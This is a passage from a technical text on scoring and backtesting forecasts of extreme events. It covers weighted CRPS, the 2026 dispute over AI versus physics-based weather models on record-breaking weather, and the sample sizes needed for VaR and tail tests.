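Selecting by the outcome is unsound for ordinary scores because it uses information that no forecaster had. (The excess PIT avoids this problem, as the previous section explained.)

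### Weighted scores

A threshold-weighted score keeps every case but counts only the part of the forecast beyond a threshold t, which the evaluator fixes in advance. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, taken over z from t upwards,

where F is the forecast distribution, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 if not. The ordinary CRPS is the same integral over all z. The weighted version equals the ordinary CRPS after raising every value below t, in both the forecast and the outcome, to t itself.

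*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a place where the temperature record is 40 °C and the forecast is normal with mean 41 and standard deviation 1. With t at the record, a temperature of 43 gives a score of 1.45. Any temperature up to 40, such as 38, gives 0.60, because the forecast put a lot of probability on a record that didn't happen.

Now suppose the forecaster exaggerates and moves the whole forecast up to a mean of 43. The score improves by 1.21, to 0.23, if the temperature reaches 43, but worsens by 1.84, to 2.44, if there is no record. If these are the only two possibilities, exaggerating improves the expected score only when the chance of 43 degrees is above 60%. An evaluator who scored only record days would see only the improvement.

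A quantile-weighted CRPS weights quantile levels instead. It is twice the integral, over all levels, of the pinball loss times a weight, which might be 1 above 0.95 and 0 elsewhere. This suits a bank that needs a 99% quantile every day, whatever the amount, while the threshold version suits a town whose flood wall has a fixed height. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, consider the quantile version generally less useful because it focuses on part of the forecast distribution rather than on particular outcomes. For example, the 99% quantile of temperature on a mild day may be far from dangerous.

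### What weighting doesn't fix

Here is how the three scores treat the forecast in the worked example:

| Score | Expected score of the perfect forecast | Extra for the wrong forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.61 | 0.00003 | 0.005% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, above 1.645 | 0.065 | 0.00003 | 0.05% |
| Quantile-weighted CRPS, levels above 0.95 | 0.0092 | 0.00003 | 0.35% |

The percentages grow only because the totals shrink. The two forecasts agree up to 1.645, so all three scores give the same difference between them in every individual case. Any test based on that difference will give the same result whichever score the evaluator picks.

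Lerch and colleagues found no general gain in power from weighting either. They compared a correct normal forecast with a heavier-tailed one, and for extreme thresholds, tests based on the unweighted logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than tests based on weighted scores. When one of the two forecasts is correct, the most powerful test uses the ratio of their densities over all the data (the Neyman–Pearson lemma), and a test based on the unweighted logarithmic score comes close to this.

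A weighted score can also hide a wrong exceedance rate. At a higher threshold of 3.25, outcomes exceed the threshold 1.29 times as often as forecast, yet the threshold-weighted CRPS is only 0.11% worse than that of a perfect forecast.

Another reason is that a single score combines calibration with how informative the forecasts are. In the earlier example of calm and turbulent days, we can score the forecast chance of an outcome above 3.32 by its squared difference from 1 if the outcome exceeds 3.32, or from 0 if it doesn't. (This is the Brier score, and the CRPS adds it up over all thresholds.) A forecaster who can't tell the days apart gives a 1% chance every day, which is right on average, and scores 0.00037 worse than the ideal. A second forecaster recognises turbulent days but always gives half the true chance, so extremes occur twice as often as forecast. The second forecaster scores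 0.00012 worse than the ideal and ranks first. This ranking is reasonable because the better-informed forecasts are more useful, but someone who took their probabilities literally would be badly underprepared for extremes.

Finally, a threshold-weighted score ignores everything below the threshold, so users who also care about ordinary days need the ordinary score as well.

### Physics-based forecasts on record days

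In 2026, researchers disagreed publicly about whether AI weather models can forecast record-breaking weather, and much of the disagreement was about how to select and score the cases. These models learn from decades of past weather. On most standard measures, they match or beat physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

The dispute started with a preprint in August 2025, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025). The journal version appeared in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four are deterministic,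 so they give a single value for each place and time instead of a distribution.

Zhang and colleagues took their records from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. A heat record is a temperature higher than any in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records over land, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell and time counts separately, so one large heatwave can produce thousands of records.

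Over all cases, the three AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. They were better on wind at nearly all forecast horizons, and only Pangu-Weather was generally worse on temperature. On record-breaking cases, however, HRES beat every AI model at almost every horizon, most clearly for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models also forecast too few records, and the further a temperature passed the old record, the further they fell short. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

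They knew about the forecaster's dilemma and warned against relying on errors on record days alone. As a check, they selected cases by the forecast, keeping only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to operational use predicted a record. HRES still did better, but this set was much smaller and left out every record that only one of the models had predicted. They also varied the warning threshold and compared how many records each model caught for a given share of false alarms. HRES again did better than each AI model.

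In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, says that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### The same information can win or lose

Researchers train deterministic AI models to minimise squared or absolute error, so the models forecast something close to the mean or median of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of those outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, and its forecasts vary about as much as real weather does.

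The simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Multiplying all the perfect forecaster's means by 1.73 makes them vary as much as the outcomes but adds no information. The expected squared error over all cases rises from 0.67 to 0.85, but on outcomes above 1.64 it falls from 2.17 to 1.45. An evaluator would conclude that the original forecasts were better overall and the rescaled ones better on extremes, much as Zhang and colleagues found for AI models and HRES.

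Errors that grow with the size of the record don't prove that forecasts are capped either. In the same simulation, nothing limits how high the forecasts can go, yet the perfect forecast is on average one third of the outcome. It falls short by an average of 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and 2.67 when the outcome is 4. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, with the forecaster's information held fixed, even an ideal mean forecast is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

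In June 2026, Biegert and colleagues tried to measure the information in each model directly. They used a form of isotonic regression to turn each model's single values into probability distributions, and scored those distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. This removes most of the advantage or disadvantage of stretching, because the regression estimates what usually follows a forecast of a given size. Using ERA5 as the truth for 2020, they found that GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and horizon they tested, including rainfall.

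This shows what someone could get out of the forecasts, not how good the published values are. The regression was also fitted to the outcomes it was scored on. When Biegert and colleagues instead fitted it to data from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES, the only two models they tested this way, mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The gap between potential and actual scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds.

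The October follow-up, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer model, Aurora, on records in 2022. All four started from the same estimate of the current weather and were checked against the same data.

| Model | Heat records missed | Predicted heat records that didn't occur | Records predicted ÷ records observed |
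|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records but raised the most false alarms. It generally had the lowest squared error for heat, cold and wind when scored only on observed records, which leaves out false alarms. This reproduces the main result of Zhang and colleagues. When scored on all cases with a threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was worse than all three AI models at longer horizons. With the recalibrated distributions from the June study, it no longer beat the AI models consistently.

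However, the threshold-weighted squared error penalises a false alarm more than the equivalent miss. Suppose the record is 40 °C. A forecast of 38 °C followed by an observed 42 °C gets a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42 °C followed by an observed 38 °C gets 12. The ordinary squared error would be 16 both times. The false alarm's penalty is three times as large because the score is designed for forecasts of the mean, which is roughly what the AI models were trained to provide. A health service that would rather prepare for a heatwave that never comes than miss a real one needs a score that gives the miss the larger penalty.

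Biegert and colleagues then split this score into information and miscalibration. All the models carried similar amounts of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather carried the least. Most of the differences in score came from miscalibration, and each metric penalizes a different kind.

HRES's over-forecasting of heat can't fully explain its small errors on record days. It also had the smallest errors on cold and wind records, even though it predicted about the right number of them (0.95 and 0.99 times the number observed). The simulation shows that a forecast can do this without any extra information, since the stretched forecasts pass 1.64 exactly as often as the outcomes do.

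### AI ensembles and record heat

Two studies from October 2026 compared full distributions, using ensembles of forecasts for the same day. This avoids the question of whether a single value represents a mean or one possible outcome.

In the study of record heat from the previous section, Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the better AI model, WeatherNext 2, improved the Brier score for records by 24%, and the other, WeatherGen, improved it by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the forecast horizon, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

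The raw physics-based ensemble is a weak baseline, because its members are too similar and weather services usually correct this before issuing forecasts. Wessel and colleagues therefore added a statistically corrected version, whose forecasts are normal distributions with the centre and spread adjusted for each grid cell. The correction improved the Brier score for records by 14%, but both AI ensembles still scored better.

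This corrected ensemble is a real example of good overall fit hiding a poor tail. Its PIT histogram looked good, and its spread matched its errors even better than the AI models' spread matched theirs. But its occurrence ratio was 0.89 at the 90th percentile and only 0.72 for records. The ratio for records means it predicted about 39% more of them than occurred. The upper tail of a normal distribution is probably too heavy for temperature at many places.

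The weighted score did not show this. The corrected ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS was 11% to 12% better than the raw ensemble's at every threshold, including records. Counting missed records was even more misleading, because only 9% to 16% of records lay above all the corrected ensemble's members, about as few as for WeatherNext 2. That count includes only days when a record occurred, so it rewards over-forecasting.

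Wessel and colleagues also suggest that HRES did well on record days because a single simulation doesn't shrink towards the mean. This can't fully explain its success. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a forecaster who drew a value at random from the perfect forecast distribution would have an expected squared error of 2.84 on the extreme outcomes, worse than the 2.17 from forecasting that distribution's mean. HRES also forecast a higher temperature than the ensemble average in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random member of a good ensemble would do so about half the time. Either HRES's forecasts contained some information about those days that the ensemble average lacked, or HRES tends to forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble in hot weather. The first possibility would support Zhang and colleagues, and the published results don't rule it out.

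Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. The table gives their improvement in threshold-weighted CRPS over the physics-based ensemble, using ERA5 as the ground truth.

| Records | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
| Wind, three of the four models | 16% to 19% | still better, by less |

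The fourth model, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting wind two days ahead. The other three models' lead on wind also shrank for larger records. At ten days ahead, two of them were about 5% worse than the ensemble for winds that exceeded the old record by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation.

For heat, by contrast, the AI models' lead grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record, reaching 55% to 62% in forecasts two days ahead. But only 28 cases passed the highest threshold, and the physics-based ensemble had predicted about eight times as many, so much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from cases that didn't break the record. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it's little help to someone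 who mainly wants to know whether the model will warn of the next record.

### Which data count as the truth?

Because nobody measures the temperature at every point of a global grid, evaluators use estimates that combine observations with a weather model, and for extremes the choice of estimate matters a great deal. Two such estimates are ERA5 and the operational analysis, which is the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

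In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's against the operational analysis. This is common practice because it avoids penalizing a model for the quirks of data it wasn't built around. They also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, measuring all three against the operational analysis, and HRES still had smaller errors on record-breaking events.

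Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and changed one thing at a time. These are typical errors two days ahead on records that they selected with ERA5:

| Records and model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
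| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, which forecast scores best depends entirely on which data are treated as the truth, since the forecasts and the selected cases stay the same. The same reversal appears when all cases are included, so it isn't specific to extremes. For wind, HRES scores best whichever data are used as the truth.

They also repeated the check on cases where both models predicted a record. For heat, GraphCast did better when scored against ERA5, and HRES did better when scored against the operational analysis. For wind, GraphCast did better against ERA5, and the two nearly tied against the operational analysis. So HRES has a clear advantage on wind when the evaluator selects cases by outcome, but that advantage disappears or reverses when the evaluator selects them by forecast.

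The ensembles' results also depend on the data used. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the operational analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their lead at the old heat record, though it mostly returned for larger records. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, which had been adapted to the operational analysis, clearly won when scored against it but had mixed results against ERA5.

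Forecasts can instead be checked against weather station readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% half a day later, while WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. The station readings aren't a completely independent check, because both estimates of the weather draw on them, but they are closer to what people experience.

### What the dispute has settled

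HRES has smaller errors than the deterministic AI models on observed records when evaluators use the operational analysis as the truth. Three research groups found this, and no later result contradicts it. Someone who reads only one temperature from a forecast, and for whom a missed record is much worse than a false alarm, has good reason to keep looking at HRES. Zhang and colleagues also sensibly recommend that both kinds of model be kept running.

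These errors don't show that HRES contains more information about coming extremes, because forecasts with no extra information can produce the same pattern. Whether HRES or an AI model scores better over all cases depends on how the score weights misses against false alarms, and no single weighting is right for every user.

For heat, the evidence favours AI ensembles over the physics-based one, and the station data make it unlikely that this result is due only to the choice of dataset used as truth. The evidence for cold comes from one study, the evidence for wind is mixed, and neither ensemble study tested rain. Both ensemble studies cover only 2022 and use an older configuration of the physics-based ensemble. According to Physics World, the original study's team is now testing probabilistic AI models.

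None of this settles whether AI models have trouble beyond their training data. A local record may resemble weather from another part of the world that was in the training data, so a good forecast of it isn't necessarily extrapolation. Wessel and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

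## How much data does a verdict on the tail need?

In the comparison of AI ensembles, only 28 cases exceeded the highest heat threshold, and many tail checks use even less data. With so few cases, a forecast may pass a test either because it is good or because the test was unlikely to detect a fault.

Suppose a bank's losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5 of 250 trading days. That is twice the intended rate, but Kupiec's likelihood ratio is 1.96, below the critical value of 3.84. The bank would fail the test only with seven or more exceedances. According to the Basel Committee's table of binomial probabilities, a model with a true exceedance rate of twice the intended one has fewer than seven in 76% of years.

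A confidence interval is more informative than a passing test result. If the days are independent, five exceedances in 250 days give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.65% to 4.6%.

The same test also rejects too many correct forecasts. A year with no exceedances gives a ratio of 5.03, so the test rejects the forecast as too cautious, but a correct forecast has an 8.1% chance of such a year. It has another 1.4% chance of being rejected for seven or more exceedances. The false alarm rate is therefore 9.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

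*Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) also suggests that 250 days, about one trading year, may be too short to represent the long-run distribution of returns. A constant quantile forecast that is right in the long run can fail in a turbulent year and look too cautious in a calm one.

### What a clean record proves

If the true exceedance rate is p, the chance of no exceedances in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

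(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For a year of 250 trading days without an exceedance, the bound is 1.2%, so the 99% quantile could still be slightly too low. For a dyke that no flood has overtopped in 30 years, the bound is about 10% a year.

Showing with 95% confidence that a forecast's exceedance rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no exceedances. But a forecast with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have none in 3,000 cases only 5% of the time, so a forecast that passes this test is usually higher than it needs to be.

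### The chance of catching a known fault

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a forecast with a given fault. In the worked example, outcomes exceed the forecast 99.9% quantile 0.33% of the time instead of 0.1%. Suppose an evaluator counts exceedances and rejects the forecast if the count reaches a threshold, set as low as possible while rejecting a correct forecast no more than 5% of the time.

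| Cases | Exceedances expected if the forecast is right | Count needed to reject | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25 | 2 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 41% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 96% |

If outcomes exceed a forecast's extreme quantile more than three times as often as they should, a test on 1,000 cases will usually miss the error. With 250 cases, there is a 44% chance that no outcome exceeds the quantile.

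It might seem sensible to test a lower level, where exceedances are more plentiful. But this also tests a milder event, and the forecast may be right about that one. Here is roughly how many cases the same kind of test needs for 80% power at each level of the worked example:

| Level | Exceedances expected in 1,000 cases | Actual ÷ intended rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 1.00 | no number is enough |
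| 0.975 | 25 | 1.06 | 80,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.29 | 8,000 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 1.62 | 4,000 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 3.27 | 2,400 |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 11.8 | 2,500 |

In this case, rarer levels need less data because the error grows faster than exceedances become rare. The amount of data needed stops falling at about the 0.999 level. At 0.9999, the verdict would also depend on as few as two outcomes, either of which could be a faulty measurement.

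If a forecast's exceedances are twice as frequent as intended at every level, the test needs about nine expected exceedances for 80% power. That means 900 cases at level 0.99 and 9,000 cases (36 years of trading days) at 0.999. If exceedances are only 50% too frequent, the test needs about 30 expected exceedances. Before looking at the result, an evaluator should therefore decide which error would matter and check that there are enough data to detect it.

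### What simulations of the tests found

Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that tests with low power can often classify inaccurate models as acceptable. Berkowitz and colleagues later measured the problem for many tests of 99% VaR. To measure false alarms, they simulated correct forecasts and used the usual large-sample critical values at the 10% level. To measure power, they simulated four trading businesses with changing volatility and forecast each one's VaR by historical simulation, which reacts too slowly to those changes. The ranges cover the four businesses.

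| Test | False alarms, 250 days | False alarms, 1,000 days | Power, 250 days | Power, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 12% | 12% | 7–21% | 1–9% |
| Christoffersen, joint | 5% | 8% | 7–23% | 4–20% |
| Dynamic quantile | 5% | 7% | 33–47% | 53–62% |
| Gaps between exceedances, geometric version | 53% | 12% | 14–41% | 4–50% |

More data made Kupiec's test worse at finding this fault. Historical simulation keeps the average exceedance rate close to 1%, so the count looks even more normal in a longer sample. The dynamic quantile test gains power with more data, but with four years of data it still misses the fault about 40% to 50% of the time.

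Some tests can't produce a result in a short sample. With 250 days and a correct forecast, 8% of samples contain no exceedances, so Christoffersen's test has no exceedances to test. The Weibull gap test failed to produce a result in 31% of samples. In the real data, one of the four businesses had a single exceedance in 623 days, so neither gap test could be computed.

The 53% false alarm rate comes from using a critical value that is valid only for large samples. Berkowitz and colleagues avoided this in their power calculations by simulating the critical values. If a 99% forecast is correct, its exceedances are independent events with a probability of 1%, so a computer can simulate records of them. Berkowitz and colleagues simulated 9,999 records for each sample size, calculated the test statistic for each and ranked the observed statistic among them. If 99 simulated values are at least as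 large as the observed one, the p-value is (99 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 1%.

Exceedance counts are whole numbers, so ties are common. The method breaks them at random, which gives exactly the intended rate of false alarms in a sample of any size. This makes the p-value trustworthy, but a sample with few exceedances still provides little evidence about the tail.

The required sample quickly becomes impractically large at rarer levels. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated a betting test of VaR and expected shortfall together. In one experiment, losses beyond the 95th percentile had a generalized Pareto tail with scale 1 and shape 0.2, but the forecaster set the shape to 0, almost the same mistake as in the worked example. When the auditor had to multiply the starting money by 20 to reject the forecasts, 6,000 days of trading (24 years) were not enough for 80% power at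 either the 99% or the 99.9% level.

Small errors take much more data to detect than large ones. For losses that follow a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the same test at the 99% level had 80% power after 176 days if the forecaster halved both risk measures. It needed about 2,300 days to reach that power if the forecasts were 20% too low, and more than 6,000 if they were 10% too low.

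The hardest fault to detect was one that begins beyond the VaR. Oestmann and Dickhaus gave the forecaster the correct 99.9% VaR but an average excess beyond it of one fortieth the true size. Even with an error this large, 6,000 days of data did not give 70% power with the threshold at 20, because they contain only six exceedances on average.

### Pooling series and places

An evaluator who can't wait 24 years can look at more series. Over 502 days, only about five exceedances are expected for each of Chen and Zhou's 92 stocks, but 462 are expected across all of them. However, when series are pooled, opposite errors can cancel, and the cases may not be independent.

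Conditional coverage makes the exceedances of one-day-ahead forecasts independent over time, but not across places on the same day. A single heatwave can push hundreds of neighbouring grid cells past their forecast quantiles, even if every forecast was correct given the information available the day before.

Suppose there are m places and the exceedances in any two of them have correlation ρ. If v is the variance of one place's exceedance indicator, the variance of the daily count is

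mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The bracket is the factor by which correlation between places increases the variance, so m places carry only as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 100 places and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 3.3. A thousand days of data from 100 places contain 100,000 cases but carry about as much information on the exceedance rate as 3,300 independent ones. Adding more places of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 3.3. Zhang and colleagues' heat records therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent records would.

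Chen and Zhou's method allows for some dependence between stocks. To find out how large the test statistic could be by chance, they repeatedly multiply each day's data by a new random number and recompute the statistic. All stocks get the same random number on a given day, which preserves the links between them. The theory still requires that the stocks can be ordered so that dependence fades quickly with distance. They checked this on earlier data and found that extreme losses were only weakly linked across most sectors, after allowing for each stock's changing volatility. A market-wide crash could still put many stocks beyond their VaR on the same day.

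### Resampling whole blocks

When exceedances are also dependent over time, as they are with overlapping ten-day forecasts, a block bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in their count. The evaluator cuts the record into blocks of consecutive days, keeping the data from all places together within each block. A computer then draws blocks at random, with replacement, until it has a new record as long as the original, and counts the exceedances. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the counts shows how uncertain the original count is.

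A 99% quantile forecast made ten days ahead might be exceeded on 30 of 1,000 days, when only 10 exceedances were expected. If the 30 were independent, their count would have a standard deviation of about 5, and the forecast would clearly be too low. But suppose they came from three heatwaves with 10 exceedances each, and each heatwave fell within a different one of fifty 20-day blocks. If we resample whole blocks to build new 1,000-day records, the number of heatwave blocks per record averages 3, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Each of those blocks adds 10 exceedances, so the exceedance count has a standard deviation of about 17, and the excess of 20 is no longer convincing.

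Resampling single days would break up the heatwaves and make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Blocks of consecutive days have to be long enough to contain a typical heatwave, but the longer the blocks are, the fewer there are to draw from. An evaluator can't learn much about how often heatwaves occur from a record with three of them, however the record is resampled.

### Extrapolating from moderate extremes

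Vidagbandji and colleagues explain that ordinary quantile regression works at level τ if the expected number of exceedances, n(1 − τ), keeps growing with the sample size n. If that number stays small, the level is too extreme for the method, and the forecaster has to extrapolate from less extreme outcomes, usually with extreme value theory.

The generalized Pareto distribution makes this easy to do. If the threshold u is the quantile at level τ₀, the quantile at a higher level τ is

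q = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

In the worked example, u is 1.645, τ₀ is 0.95 and σ is 1. A sample of 1,000 cases has about 50 excesses over this threshold, and the usual large-sample formula for the standard error of the estimated shape, (1 + ξ)/√50, gives about 0.18. If the true shape is 0.25, estimates of 0 and 0.5 are both quite possible. They imply very different extremes:

| Level | Shape 0 | Shape 0.25 (true) | Shape 0.5 |
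|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.25 | 3.63 | 4.12 |
| 0.999 | 5.56 | 8.28 | 13.79 |
| 0.9999 | 7.86 | 16.56 | 44.37 |

The highest estimate is 27% above the lowest at level 0.99 and almost six times the lowest at level 0.9999. In practice the evaluator would also estimate the scale, and a higher shape estimate usually comes with a lower scale estimate, which narrows the range somewhat. Reducing the standard error of the shape to 0.05 would still take about 625 excesses, or 12,500 cases.

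Lowering the threshold gives more excesses, but the formula may not hold at the lower threshold. A threshold at the 80th percentile would give 200 excesses in this sample. Three quarters of them would come from outcomes below 1.645, which follow a normal distribution and contain no information about the heavy tail.

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to estimate the shape, often performs poorly in small samples. Vidagbandji and colleagues therefore add a penalty that steers estimates away from extremely heavy tails. The penalty makes the estimates more stable, but it is another assumption and could make them too low when the true tail is very heavy.

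Extrapolation is often the only way to estimate a 10,000-year flood. But an extrapolated quantile is itself a forecast, and it depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail. If it disagrees with the forecast being evaluated, the error may lie in that assumption rather than in the forecast.

### Letting evidence build up

A supervisor who starts a new 250-day test every year discards the evidence from all previous years. The betting audits described by Antonov and colleagues accumulate evidence from year to year, and they limit the chance of a false alarm no matter how often anyone checks the results.

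Suppose an auditor of the worked example knows that outcomes exceed the forecast 99.9% quantile 0.33% of the time. The best bet against the forecast multiplies the auditor's money by 3.27 after each exceedance and by 0.9977 after every other case. A year of 250 cases with no exceedances leaves 57% of the money, so one such year doesn't erase earlier evidence. On average, the money reaches 20 times its starting value after about 2,100 cases, close to the 2,400 that the fixed count test needs for 80% power.

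Real auditors don't know the true rate and have to learn how much to bet, which takes data. In Oestmann and Dickhaus's experiment with a true shape of 0.2, a fixed count test at the 99.9% level would have needed about 3,300 cases for 80% power, while their betting test needed more than 6,000. The two tests don't check quite the same thing, but the difference gives some idea of how much extra data this learning takes.

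An auditor can manage with less data by lowering the threshold for rejection. With a threshold of 2.2 instead of 20, the betting test needed about 3,200 days. But Ville's inequality then guarantees only that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most about 45%. A threshold this low is suitable for prompting a closer look at a model, but not for rejecting it.

Betting is also a simple way to pool dependent series. An auditor can split the starting money equally among 100 places and bet on each separately. If each bet is fair given everything known beforehand, the total is fair too, however closely the places are linked. The limit on false alarms therefore holds even if a heatwave makes many bets pay off at once.

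### Testing many things at once

Suppose an evaluator checks five quantile levels for each of 20 series, which makes 100 tests. Even if every forecast is right, about five tests will fail at the 5% significance level, and reporting only those five would make good forecasts look bad.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each of the 100 hypotheses at the 0.05% level instead of 5% keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But each added test makes the threshold stricter for all the others, so unnecessary tests make it harder to detect poor forecasts in the important ones. With 1,000 cases, an evaluator would need 23 exceedances of a 99% quantile to reject it, instead of 16. If the true exceedance rate is 2%, the chance of rejecting the quantile falls from about 85% to 28%.

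Berkowitz and colleagues applied 11 tests to each of the four businesses in their bank data and obtained 42 p-values, since two could not be computed. They concluded that the VaR was inaccurate for three of the four businesses. Nine p-values were below 10%, compared with about four expected by chance. The smallest was 0.009, so none would meet the 0.0024 threshold of a Bonferroni correction for 42 tests.

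That correction is too strict here because many of the tests are sensitive to the same features of the data. But the evidence is uneven. One business failed only one test, with a p-value of 0.04. Another failed six of nine, but it had only one exceedance in 623 days, and several of those failures probably reflect the same shortage of exceedances.

Joint tests of several quantile levels, such as those in *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016), replace many p-values with one. But they protect against false alarms only if the evaluator chooses the levels before seeing the outcomes.

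Someone who chooses the level after seeing the outcomes can make a correct forecast look wrong without openly running many tests. Suppose an evaluator takes the five outcomes that were most extreme according to the forecast, considers a level just below each, and picks the one that makes the forecast look worst. A nominal 5% test then rejects a correct forecast about 14% of the time. An evaluator who finds a suspicious level this way should write it down and test it on new data.
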